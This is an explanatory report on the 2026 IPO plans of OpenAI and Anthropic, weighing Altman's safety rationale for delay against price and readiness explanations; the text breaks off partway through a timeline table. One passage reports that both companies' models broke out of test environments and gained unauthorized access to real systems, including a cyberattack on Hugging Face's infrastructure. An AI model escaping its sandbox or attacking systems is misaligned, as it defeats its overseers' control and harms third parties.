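# Why Anthropic went public in 2026 and OpenAI put off its IPO

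## The two companies and their listing plans up to September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are rival American developers of artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2026, each announced that it had begun preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year and gave AI safety as the reason. Anthropic went ahead with its IPO, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The sale raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest IPO in history according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

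OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and Codex, an AI agent that writes software. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). In 2025 it converted into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. On 31 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and revenue of $2 billion a month. The same day it closed a funding round with $122 billion of committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion. Three technology companies committed most of the money: Amazon $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank $30 billion each. Microsoft, an older backer, also took part. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued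 at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone, which gave OpenAI a financial reason to list at some point.

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which it sells largely to businesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded it in 2021 with former OpenAI colleagues. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. On 28 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February. The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. The total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, which has also invested in OpenAI. The new valuation put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and made it the world's most valuable AI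 start-up, Quartz (2026) reported.

### Terms for value, revenue and spending

Both valuations are post-money, meaning they include the new cash. The pre-money valuations, which exclude it, were $900 billion for Anthropic and $730 billion for OpenAI. Each company negotiated its valuation with a limited group of investors, and that figure stands until the next round, whereas the market reprices a listed company every trading day.

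Fast-growing companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's revenue of $2 billion a month gives a run rate of $24 billion, and in May Anthropic reported a run rate of more than $47 billion. A company's revenue multiple is its valuation divided by its annual revenue or run rate, and it roughly measures how much future growth investors are paying for. On these figures, OpenAI's multiple was about 36 and Anthropic's about 21. The comparison is loose because the figures are two months apart and companies count revenue differently. Gross revenue includes the share that partners keep when they resell a product and net revenue excludes it, so a company that reports gross revenue looks bigger than one that reports net revenue on the same sales.

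Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds its cash income in a period. It can differ widely from the net loss, which also includes charges that involve no cash payment. A compute commitment is a contract to buy computing capacity over future years. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Anthropic took on $517 billion of these commitments in the 11 months to August 2026. They cover 14.8 gigawatts of capacity (the industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw). Because the payments are spread over years, a company can have very large commitments while its current cash burn is modest.

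### How a US company goes public

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, unless an exemption applies. It normally does this on Form S-1, which consists mostly of a prospectus describing the business, its risks, its finances and its plans for the money. For a company that has never reported publicly, this is often the only place where an outsider can find such detail. Companies the size of OpenAI and Anthropic must include three years of audited accounts, according to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*.

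SEC staff read the draft and send comments, mainly on disclosures that appear to break SEC rules or accounting standards, or that seem unclear or seriously incomplete. The company revises the draft until it has dealt with the comments. The staff do not assess whether the shares are worth buying or vouch for the document's accuracy. Investors in an AI company therefore cannot take SEC clearance as evidence that the price is sensible or the technology is safe.

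A company can go through this review in private, as OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to do. It must then publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before the roadshow, when the company and its banks present the offering to investors and collect orders. The banks, called underwriters, compile these orders into a book showing how many shares each investor wants and at what price. They use the book to recommend a price, and the company makes the final decision.

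The interests of the company and its banks conflict when they set the offer price. A higher price brings in more money for the company and usually for the banks, which typically earn a percentage of the amount raised. But the banks also have to satisfy the clients who buy the shares, and those clients profit if the price jumps on the first day. If it does, the company might have raised more by selling the shares at a higher price.

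Once SEC staff declare the registration effective, the sale can go ahead and the shares can start trading. Most of the shares in an IPO go to the banks' institutional and wealthy clients at the offer price. Nearly everyone else buys afterwards on the exchange at the market price. Supply is short at first because founders, employees and early investors have usually agreed not to sell during a lock-up period, typically 180 days. A steep rise on the first day can reflect that shortage as much as a high opinion of the company, and the price may fall when the lock-up ends. After the IPO, the company has to publish its accounts every quarter.

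Anthropic spent 21 weeks in the private stage and 24 days in the public stage. It submitted its draft on 1 June and made its full finances public for the first time on 26 October, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026).

### What a confidential submission leaves open

A confidential submission commits a company to very little. SEC staff explain in *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of answers to common questions, that a draft does not count as a filing. The company owes no registration fee yet, and nobody has to sign the document. The company may not start selling shares based on a draft, but it may issue a short public notice under SEC Rule 135. Both companies' June announcements were Rule 135 notices, which is one reason they are so brief.

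If markets stall, a company can also in some instances withdraw its draft without the stigma of a failed offering, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. OpenAI and Anthropic gave up part of that protection when they announced their submissions, because people would notice if no offering followed.

Filing confidentially can also help a company against a rival. In Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, said in June that if one of the two companies published extensive information first, public and regulatory attention might shift to it, and the other could study those disclosures and adjust its own. By September OpenAI could put off its listing with little procedural difficulty because it had no public offering to cancel, and it could read Anthropic's accounts before publishing its own. Going second also had a drawback. Constellation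 Research's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* warned that capital was limited for three offerings, by Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, that might each value the company above $1 trillion.

### The June submissions

The main dates, all in 2026, run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | OpenAI closes a funding round at $852 billion post-money |
| 28 May | Anthropic announces a funding round at $965 billion post-money |
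| 1 June | Anthropic announces its confidential submission |
| 8 June | OpenAI announces its confidential submission |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and publishes a warning |
| 12 September | Altman rules out a 2026 listing; Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower AI development |
| 26 October | Anthropic's S-1 becomes public |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |

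Anthropic (2026) said in a notice on 1 June that its submission to the SEC gave it "the option to go public" once the SEC had finished its review. The offering would depend on market conditions and other factors, and the company had not yet set a price or a number of shares.

OpenAI followed a week later with a more casual announcement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), in which it wrote, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it". The company had not decided on timing and said a listing might be some way off because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company". It called the decision a complicated set of trade-offs and left open the possibility of listing sooner.

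Some outlets date OpenAI's filing to May. OpenAI announced it on 8 June, saying only that it had submitted "recently". The May date could refer to the submission itself or to press reports that the company was preparing to file. The second seems more likely, because Constellation Research, writing after Anthropic's announcement of 1 June, cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was still "looking to file". That report could have been a few days old by then, so OpenAI may still have submitted at the end of May.

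OpenAI hesitated in June even though much of the groundwork was in place. Altman had called an IPO the "most likely path" the previous autumn, given how much capital the company needed. In April Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told the Associated Press that she wanted the company to be ready, and that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets". In May a federal court had thrown out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, after a jury found that he had sued too late. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were working on a listing that could come as early as the autumn, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. Axios also cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets and that Altman and Friar disagreed about when to list.

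OpenAI did not say which things would be easier to do as a private company. They may have included safety work, but the announcement does not mention it. In a separate statement the same day, Altman named three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up economic growth, and to give everyone a personal artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses humans at many tasks. The company was meanwhile working toward a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees of a private company can sell shares at a set price. Such sales remove one of the usual pressures to list, which comes from shareholders who cannot turn their valuable shares into cash.

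### The week of 8 to 14 September

Altman made his safety argument in September, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. One incident was a cyberattack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. PBS reported that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

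On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people, and "self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026).

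It carried weight because people still working at Anthropic agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, replied that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans. He estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He gave Anthropic credit for its efforts but said that it still had no "plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clear it would find one in time, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams and was speaking for himself, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

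Hubinger's estimate was less unusual than the headlines implied. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the typical respondent gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from a loss of control over advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming, though, because it covers only ten years and the survey question had no such limit.

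Coxon does not fit well with critics' long-held suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger of AI to raise their valuations. That suspicion was bound to come up with two IPOs in preparation, but he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still held a stake in OpenAI. His evidence about Anthropic was thin, since he had worked there for four months and said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared what competition would lead it to do later.

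Both companies were still developing AI. On the day of Coxon's post, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. On 9 September, three days before Altman announced anything, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was aiming to list in mid-October at the earliest, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It also reported that OpenAI wanted a valuation of more than $1 trillion and that its timeline had already "slipped towards next year".

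On Saturday 12 September, Fortune released an interview in which Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and said OpenAI would not list in 2026 (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). On the same day, Amodei published his essay urging AI companies to slow the improvement of their most advanced models, but he did not call off Anthropic's IPO. By Monday 14 September, when AI-related shares fell around the world, Anthropic had reportedly settled on Nasdaq and was considering a share sale of up to $100 billion.

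The two chief executives said on the same day that AI was moving too fast, but they drew opposite conclusions about selling shares. It is unclear whether safety decided the matter for OpenAI, which had already leaned towards staying private in June and whose IPO date had reportedly slipped before Altman spoke. OpenAI may have been holding out for a higher price, or its finances may have been less ready for inspection than Anthropic's. It is also unclear why Anthropic, which wanted the industry to slow down, would sell shares to people who were paying for its growth, and whether it could still slow down once they were shareholders.

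## OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, AI safety

Altman gave his reason on Friday 11 September, three days after Coxon's resignation, in an interview with Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. He called a listing then "ill-advised" given "everything happening with safety", and said OpenAI felt no pressure to go public. When Shontell pressed him on whether he was ruling out 2026 in favour of 2027, he replied, "I would say not 2026." Ma reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had "a lot of stuff to do", such as meeting the demands of safety and alignment and working out how the industry and governments could cooperate. Berkowitz and Phifer quote him as saying he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company".

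Altman set two conditions for a listing. The business has to be ready, and the company has to be ready given "what the moment is like in society with this technology". The second condition is unusual, because companies usually time an IPO by their own results and the state of the market. He explained that "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability". The words "at each level" suggest repeated pauses rather than one long one, with people and governments getting used to each generation of models before developers release the next. He said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reach new levels, so that work on safety and alignment could catch up. Earlier that week, according to a Bloomberg report that Ma cites, he had told staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work.

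Altman also said that OpenAI should not train or release a model unless it can make a credible safety case, meaning an argument that people can monitor and control the model and that it will act as they intend. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarizes his position as that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. According to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Altman would have no problem defying his investors if he had to pause or stop development.

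Altman connected all this to OpenAI's corporate structure. "We have put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time," he said, and the present moment "is kind of why". He was referring to the nonprofit's control of the company, which lets outside investors supply money without having final control. He said that fulfilling the mission may require decisions that are "not obviously in the interest of our business" or of the shareholders.

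### The argument step by step

Put in order, Altman's remarks make the following argument:

1. Keeping powerful AI safe may require OpenAI to pause training, hold back a finished model or make some other choice that costs it money.
2. OpenAI expects to face such choices soon.
3. A listed company comes under pressure to justify them to its shareholders, who may sell, complain or sue.
4. OpenAI can therefore make these choices more freely if it stays private for now.

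There was good reason to expect costly choices, because OpenAI had just made one. In August it said it had paused AI training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it announced new security measures, Fortune reported. Altman called the attack OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. A pause like that is expensive because the company keeps paying for staff and computing capacity while its rivals continue training. Later that month, Altman told TIME magazine that OpenAI had made "some missteps" and was slowing down, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026).

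The August pause also shows that OpenAI could stop training while it was private and had a draft S-1 on file with the SEC. People disagree about whether stopping would have been harder if the company had been publicly traded.

### Earlier versions

Altman had worried about public shareholders for years. In June 2023, at an event in Abu Dhabi, he said there was a "nontrivial" chance that OpenAI would one day have to make "a very strange decision", and that he did not want "to be sued by…public market, Wall Street, etc." *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) notes that he did not explain what the decision might be. Investors then valued the company at nearly $30 billion, a small fraction of its 2026 valuation. He made the remark three years before OpenAI submitted its draft S-1, which is good evidence that he did not invent the argument in September to cover a delay. It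 is weaker evidence that the argument is why OpenAI put off the IPO, because he held the same general view in June 2026, when OpenAI submitted the draft anyway.

He has also given reasons unrelated to safety for disliking public markets. "Am I excited to be a public company CEO? 0%," he said on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025. He added that it would be "really annoying" in some ways for OpenAI to be public. In the same conversation he conceded that the company needed "lots of capital" and would at some point cross "all of the shareholder limits", as Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*. US law requires companies whose number of shareholders exceeds those limits to report publicly, even if they have never held an IPO. So nine months before the Fortune interview, Altman already wanted to put off a listing for convenience, but expected that he could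 not do so forever.

Altman gave the version closest to September's in a Slack message to staff on 8 June, the day OpenAI announced its confidential submission. The Information first reported the message two days later. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026) reports that he expected an IPO "within the next year", but said that many things could bring it forward or push it back, and that filing now "gives us optionality if we want to go sooner".

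Recursive self-improvement was one of the things that could delay OpenAI's IPO. The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year the Information reports* quotes Altman as writing that the faster such a "takeoff" looked, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO". A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do the research. Altman's reason was that AI might transform the world in ways nobody expected, and OpenAI could have "good reasons to be a private company" while that was happening, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* also quotes.

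It is unclear from the quoted passages whether Altman's reason for waiting was safety, money or both. The safety argument is that if AI begins to improve itself, OpenAI may have to decide within days whether to stop a training run, and Altman may not want to explain himself to the stock market while he does it. But a company that expects its technology to leap ahead also has a financial reason to wait, because shares it sells before the leap will fetch less than shares it sells afterwards.

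OpenAI also had some control over the condition it was waiting on, because it was trying to bring about the development that, by Altman's reasoning, would make a listing unwise. The first of the three goals he announced that same day was to build an automated AI researcher, which is the main ingredient of recursive self-improvement.

However, The Information reported that OpenAI could list sooner because it needed so much capital for computing, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly prepares new AI model and expects to go public*. So in June, Altman treated a fast takeoff as one consideration to weigh against others. By September he was presenting safety as the reason, although the 2027 date had already surfaced in June with a different explanation, as Stan (2026) points out in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*.

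### What a listing would change

The best evidence against the inference comes from an interview Altman recorded with Vanity Fair on the same day as the Fortune interview, which the magazine published on 5 October. Mark Guiducci asked him whether going public would change the soul of the company. Altman replied that a listed OpenAI would still be governed by a nonprofit and would remind potential investors that "we are going to put the mission first". Guiducci then asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the stock fell. "Then it falls," Altman said. "Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also said OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could.

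If that is right, OpenAI could still do whatever safety might require after a listing, because the nonprofit would keep control and Altman would ignore the share price. If shareholders would in practice weaken the company's resolve, OpenAI has a good reason to stay private, but future buyers of its shares have less reason to believe the promise. The two interviews are compatible only if Altman means that a listing would make safety decisions harder but not impossible. OpenAI made the same modest claim in its June announcement when it said that some things were "likely easier" for a private company.

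Pausing research would be easier in some ways for a private company. OpenAI can explain a pause in confidence to a limited group of large investors before its rivals hear of it, and those investors cannot quickly sell their shares. If a listed company suddenly halted its main research programme, its share price would fall within minutes. Staff paid partly in shares would lose wealth because of a decision that some of them might have opposed. Altman told Vanity Fair that he expected OpenAI's shares to be very volatile from quarter to quarter.

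The word "moment" also points to timing. To sell shares in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI would have had to publish a prospectus setting out its plans and risks. In September it was considering whether to slow its most advanced work, and Altman was hinting at a pact with other AI companies to slow down. A prospectus written that month could have been out of date by the roadshow, and buyers can sue over a prospectus that misled them. This is a sound reason not to sell shares in those months, even if public shareholders are no worse for safety than private ones. It would also apply to Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown in the same week.

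Private investors, however, also want their money back. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that they have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh these investors' interests whether or not its shares trade on an exchange. Because OpenAI spends so heavily, it must also raise money regularly, and investors unhappy about a pause can decline to join the next round or insist on a lower price.

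A deal with Amazon may even push OpenAI to be less cautious while it stays private. Until it lists, OpenAI can collect Amazon's conditional $35 billion only by reaching the agreed technological milestone. A long pause in development could delay that payment, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to hurry that a listing would remove.

Altman's motives for waiting are not clear from his finances. He told Vanity Fair that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment, and that he now regrets not having taken any. He would therefore gain little financially from an early listing or from a higher price later. But a listing could change his job, because, as Rogelberg notes, public companies face more scrutiny and regulatory oversight, and their founders tend to have less influence. A chief executive who is sure of his own judgement on safety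 will see that as a danger, but people who are less sure of his judgement will value the scrutiny, because while OpenAI stays private, outsiders learn about its pauses and accidents mostly when it chooses to report them.

### What OpenAI undertook to do with the time

The safety argument is not a reason to think 2027 would be a better year to go public than 2026. Models will presumably be more capable by then, and if self-improvement speeds up, the costly decisions will come more often. On that argument alone, OpenAI would stay private indefinitely. A delay of some months makes sense only if OpenAI, or the world, can get something done in that time.

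Altman said in September that this work involved safety, alignment, and cooperation between companies and governments. In the remarks that Ma and Berkowitz and Phifer report, he gave no deadlines or test for deciding when society would be ready. Four days after the interview, Garfinkle wrote in Fortune's newsletter that it "remains unclear" what action would follow.

Altman's most definite commitment was the rule about safety cases. It could cost OpenAI a lot of money, because the company would earn nothing from a model that failed to meet it. But OpenAI makes the safety case for each of its own models and, according to Altman, decides whether it is good enough. The rule covers training as well as release, so it should have applied to the significantly more powerful model that OpenAI had begun training by 8 September. The rule also doesn't require OpenAI to be private, and the company could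 publish it in a prospectus.

The leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump in autumn 2026, according to a headline of 5 October on Fortune's *Sam Altman* topic page. On 3 December the White House said that six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Altman's rule about safety cases lacked a check of this kind, and outside audits are a step towards the joint standards he had asked for. But the other five companies had accepted the same commitments while listed on the stock market, either directly or through a parent company, and by then only OpenAI was not.

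## The competing explanation that OpenAI was holding out for a trillion-dollar price

Eleven weeks before Altman gave safety as his reason, the press reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a 2027 listing because he wanted the stock market to value the company at $1 trillion. According to these reports, his advisers doubted that it would do so in 2026, and he preferred waiting to accepting less. A related explanation is that OpenAI was not ready, because it still lacked the internal procedures and settled spending plans that a listed company needs. The two explanations overlap, since investors pay less for a company whose accounts and plans they do not trust.

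### The June reports of delay

The New York Times broke the story on 25 June, citing three people involved in the discussions. OpenAI had been aiming to list in the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and had already hired bankers and lawyers, according to The Decoder's summary, *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. Its advisers now told Altman he could list in 2027 at $1 trillion, or sooner at a lower valuation. Altman called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter". The advisers also warned that individual investors were unlikely to show much enthusiasm.

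Altman's trillion-dollar target was $148 billion, or 17%, above OpenAI's last post-money valuation of $852 billion. Quartz put the gap at nearly $270 billion because it used the pre-money figure of $730 billion. The target was also less ambitious than it had once been. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) had mentioned the same sum the previous October, when private investors valued the company at $500 billion. The private valuation rose by 70% over the next eight months while the target stayed the same, and the advisers still did not think the public would pay that price.

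The advisers were estimating, because nobody had yet asked investors for orders. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, cites a CNBC report of 26 June that OpenAI had held no pre-IPO meetings with investors. But the advisers' caution is believable. Shares in Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the banks leading the offering, slipped on the news. If the advisers included those banks, they were recommending a delay at the expense of their own fees, although they also had reason to fear a failed offering. The account of Altman's refusal comes entirely from unnamed sources.

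The 17% gap between a valuation of $852 billion and one of $1 trillion is not an obvious reason to put off an IPO. According to Reuters, OpenAI had considered raising at least $60 billion. New shareholders would have received 6% of the company for $60 billion at the higher valuation and 7% at the lower one. Holding out for $1 trillion would have saved the existing owners about one percentage point, worth roughly $10 billion, which is small compared with the $63 billion in cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2027.

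Altman may have cared more about other effects of the price. At a listing price of $852 billion or less, the investors who had just put in $122 billion would have made no gain. A disappointing price would also have made it harder to keep employees, who hold shares too. OpenAI hoped to buy other companies with its shares, Reuters reported, and a higher share price would have let it do so with fewer of them. If "lower" meant well below $852 billion, the direct cost would have been much larger than $10 billion.

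### SpaceX's IPO and its share price

The advisers could point to SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. It sold shares to the public at $135 each and began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June. It raised $75 billion, a record at the time, and closed its first day up 19% at about $161, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026). The price peaked at $225.64 on 16 June, the third day of trading. By 23 June it had fallen by about a third, touching roughly $147, below the $150 at which trading had opened, as Tolomia (2026) reported. It closed near $153 on 25 June, the day of the New York Times story.

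The fall in SpaceX's share price mattered to OpenAI because both companies wanted to raise so much money. American IPOs raised only about $45 billion in total in 2025. Institutional investors alone may not want to absorb an offering larger than that, so the seller also needs many retail investors who will keep their shares after the first week. SpaceX had attracted many retail buyers, but its share price suggested that their enthusiasm could fade within days. OpenAI would have been asking the same people for tens of billions of dollars more a few months later, at about the same time as Anthropic.

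In June, though, the evidence was weaker than the size of the fall suggests. At $153, investors who had bought in the IPO were still up 13%, and only those who had bought on the exchange near the peak had lost money. SpaceX had sold all the shares it offered at its asking price, as a company seeking $1 trillion would hope to do. Its experience cast doubt on whether a high price would last, which OpenAI had reason to care about because it would need to sell more shares later and its employees would be unable to sell during the lock-up.

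The case for caution became stronger over the summer. On 15 July SpaceX's shares fell below the offer price for the first time, to $132.28, before closing at $135.27, according to Reuters' *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price for the first time* (2026). By late July they were trading around $113.50, a loss of about 16% for buyers in the IPO, according to Mercer Advisors' *What happened to SpaceX's stock price after its IPO?*. SpaceX's lock-up was also due to end in stages, so that insiders could sell at least 20% of their shares after its second-quarter results and the rest by December. An autumn listing by OpenAI would have had to compete with those shares for buyers.

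A bad first few months of trading do not settle what a company is worth. Facebook's shares lost about half their value in the three months after its May 2012 IPO and took more than 14 months to climb back above the offer price, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Facebook later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its example also shows that a seller waiting for investors' mood to improve may have to wait more than a year.

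### PitchBook's case that the delay was about price

The most detailed argument for the price explanation comes from Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst who had commented on the June filings. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note dated 13 July, treats market volatility as the official reason for the delay and ranks four others above it:

1. **SpaceX's fall.** Demand for a huge company that investors value mainly for its prospects can fade soon after the first-day jump, and advisers cannot predict how long retail buyers will stay.
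2. **Comparison with Anthropic.** A prospectus in the autumn would have put OpenAI's large loss for 2025 beside Anthropic's first operating profit. In 2027 OpenAI could lead with its results for 2026.
3. **A changing spending plan.** In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI spoke of about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments. By February it was describing about $600 billion of computing costs up to 2030. A prospectus would have to state precisely what the company owes, including payments for capacity it may never use.
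4. **No pressure to list.** OpenAI had raised $181.2 billion from investors, no loan terms required an IPO, and employees could sell shares through the planned tender offer.

Only the first of these is directly about what investors would pay in 2026. The second and third concern what a prospectus would reveal, so they support the claim that OpenAI was not ready as much as the claim that it wanted more money. The second also assumes that the 2026 accounts would look better than those for 2025, which was doubtful while operating losses were growing. The lack of pressure to list explains why OpenAI was able to wait, but it would have been able to wait for the same reason if Altman's motive had been safety. Rolfes gives no measurements to support the ranking, so the order reflects his judgement.

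Rolfes's central claim is that "choosing time over price is itself a price". Nobody had tested whether the wider public would pay even $852 billion, and the advisers' two options were the closest thing to a test. He reasons that a company confident of getting $1 trillion would have sold its shares. Since OpenAI decided to wait, he infers that its managers, who knew more about demand than anyone outside, expected to get less.

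This argument is partly persuasive. Altman had wanted to list in 2026, and the advisers did not offer him a $1 trillion valuation that year. But Rolfes also infers that investors would have paid no more than the $852 billion valuation of the last private round. That does not follow, because advisers who expected $950 billion would have given Altman the same two options.

The argument also depends on Rolfes's conclusion that price was the only open question. He points out that Musk's lawsuit was over, the SEC had the draft S-1 and the banks were at work. But OpenAI still had more to do than agree on a price. It had announced its submission just 17 days before the New York Times report, and Anthropic took 21 weeks to get from that stage to a public S-1. At the same pace, OpenAI would have published its S-1 in early November and started trading towards the end of that month, so the September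 debut that Altman had reportedly planned was unlikely at any price. A 2026 listing was still feasible.

Rolfes also makes a case that waiting was rational. By 2027 OpenAI might be earning as much from businesses, which brought in just over 40% of its revenue, as from consumers. It expected to reach that point by the end of 2026. Advertising and shopping in ChatGPT, still at the trial stage, might also have become major sources of revenue. If both happened, a $1 trillion valuation would be much easier to defend. He objects that OpenAI would be betting on its own performance and the stock market at the same time, and that AI companies have no special skill at predicting the market. The delay would also let Anthropic's share price become the benchmark for OpenAI's. In both arguments price is the motive, and the only dispute is whether Altman was wise to hold out for it.

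Finally, Rolfes says he would be proved wrong if OpenAI listed in 2026 after all, or if it published an S-1 that justified $1 trillion without the wait. Either would suggest that OpenAI had only been avoiding a crowded market. Neither had happened by 4 December, when Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the company still planned to list in 2027. That counts against the crowded-market theory, but it does not help to choose between price and safety, because a company delaying for safety would also have stayed private and kept its S-1 confidential.

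### Sarah Friar's preference for 2027

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had favoured a 2027 listing well before SpaceX listed. Reuters reported in October 2025 that she had told some associates the company was aiming for that year, though some advisers expected a listing around late 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson said an IPO was "not our focus". By January 2026 the company seemed to be leaning towards the earlier date. It had started informal talks with banks and hired finance executives for a listing in the fourth quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026).

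Friar and Altman reportedly disagreed about that plan. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans* recounts a 5 April report in The Information that Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, while Friar had suggested to colleagues that the company might not be ready. She thought OpenAI still had organizational and procedural work to do. She also questioned whether it needed to spend so much on servers and whether its slowing revenue growth could support its spending commitments. Notebookcheck notes that Reuters could not verify the report. In a follow-up column, The Information reported that Altman had kept Friar out of some key meetings and made her report to one of his subordinates.

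On 27 April Altman and Friar issued a joint statement calling reports of friction over computing costs "ridiculous". In a note the next day, also titled *OpenAI* (2026), Rolfes argued that such a denial usually means the report is close to the truth. That is weak reasoning, since executives would deny a false report too. His forecast in the same note is more useful. He moved the realistic date for an IPO from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the middle or end of 2027, because OpenAI had missed revenue targets and investors would want to see how it could pay for its infrastructure. He wrote this more than six weeks before SpaceX's shares began trading, so the fall in their price cannot have created the case for 2027. In his July note, Rolfes says the fall settled an argument that Altman and Friar had been having for eight months.

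On 19 August Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027". She said it could list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", meaning if growth kept speeding up, and told staff not to worry if Anthropic went first because "we are running our own race". PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) takes these remarks from a CNBC report. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner* reports that she also called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility over timing.

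These remarks are good evidence that business results were driving the timetable in August. OpenAI had recently paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, so Friar could easily have named safety as a reason to wait, but in the published accounts she mentions only growth and funding. Those accounts contain only a few sentences, though, passed on by two unnamed people, and a finance chief would naturally discuss an IPO in financial terms even if Altman had other concerns.

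### What the order of events shows

The dates can be used to test both the claim that the September alarm caused the delay and the opposite claim that Altman thought of safety only after failing to get his price.

| Date | Event | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Reuters reports that Friar is aiming for 2027 | Readiness |
| 5 April 2026 | The Information reports that Friar doubts OpenAI can be ready in 2026 | Readiness |
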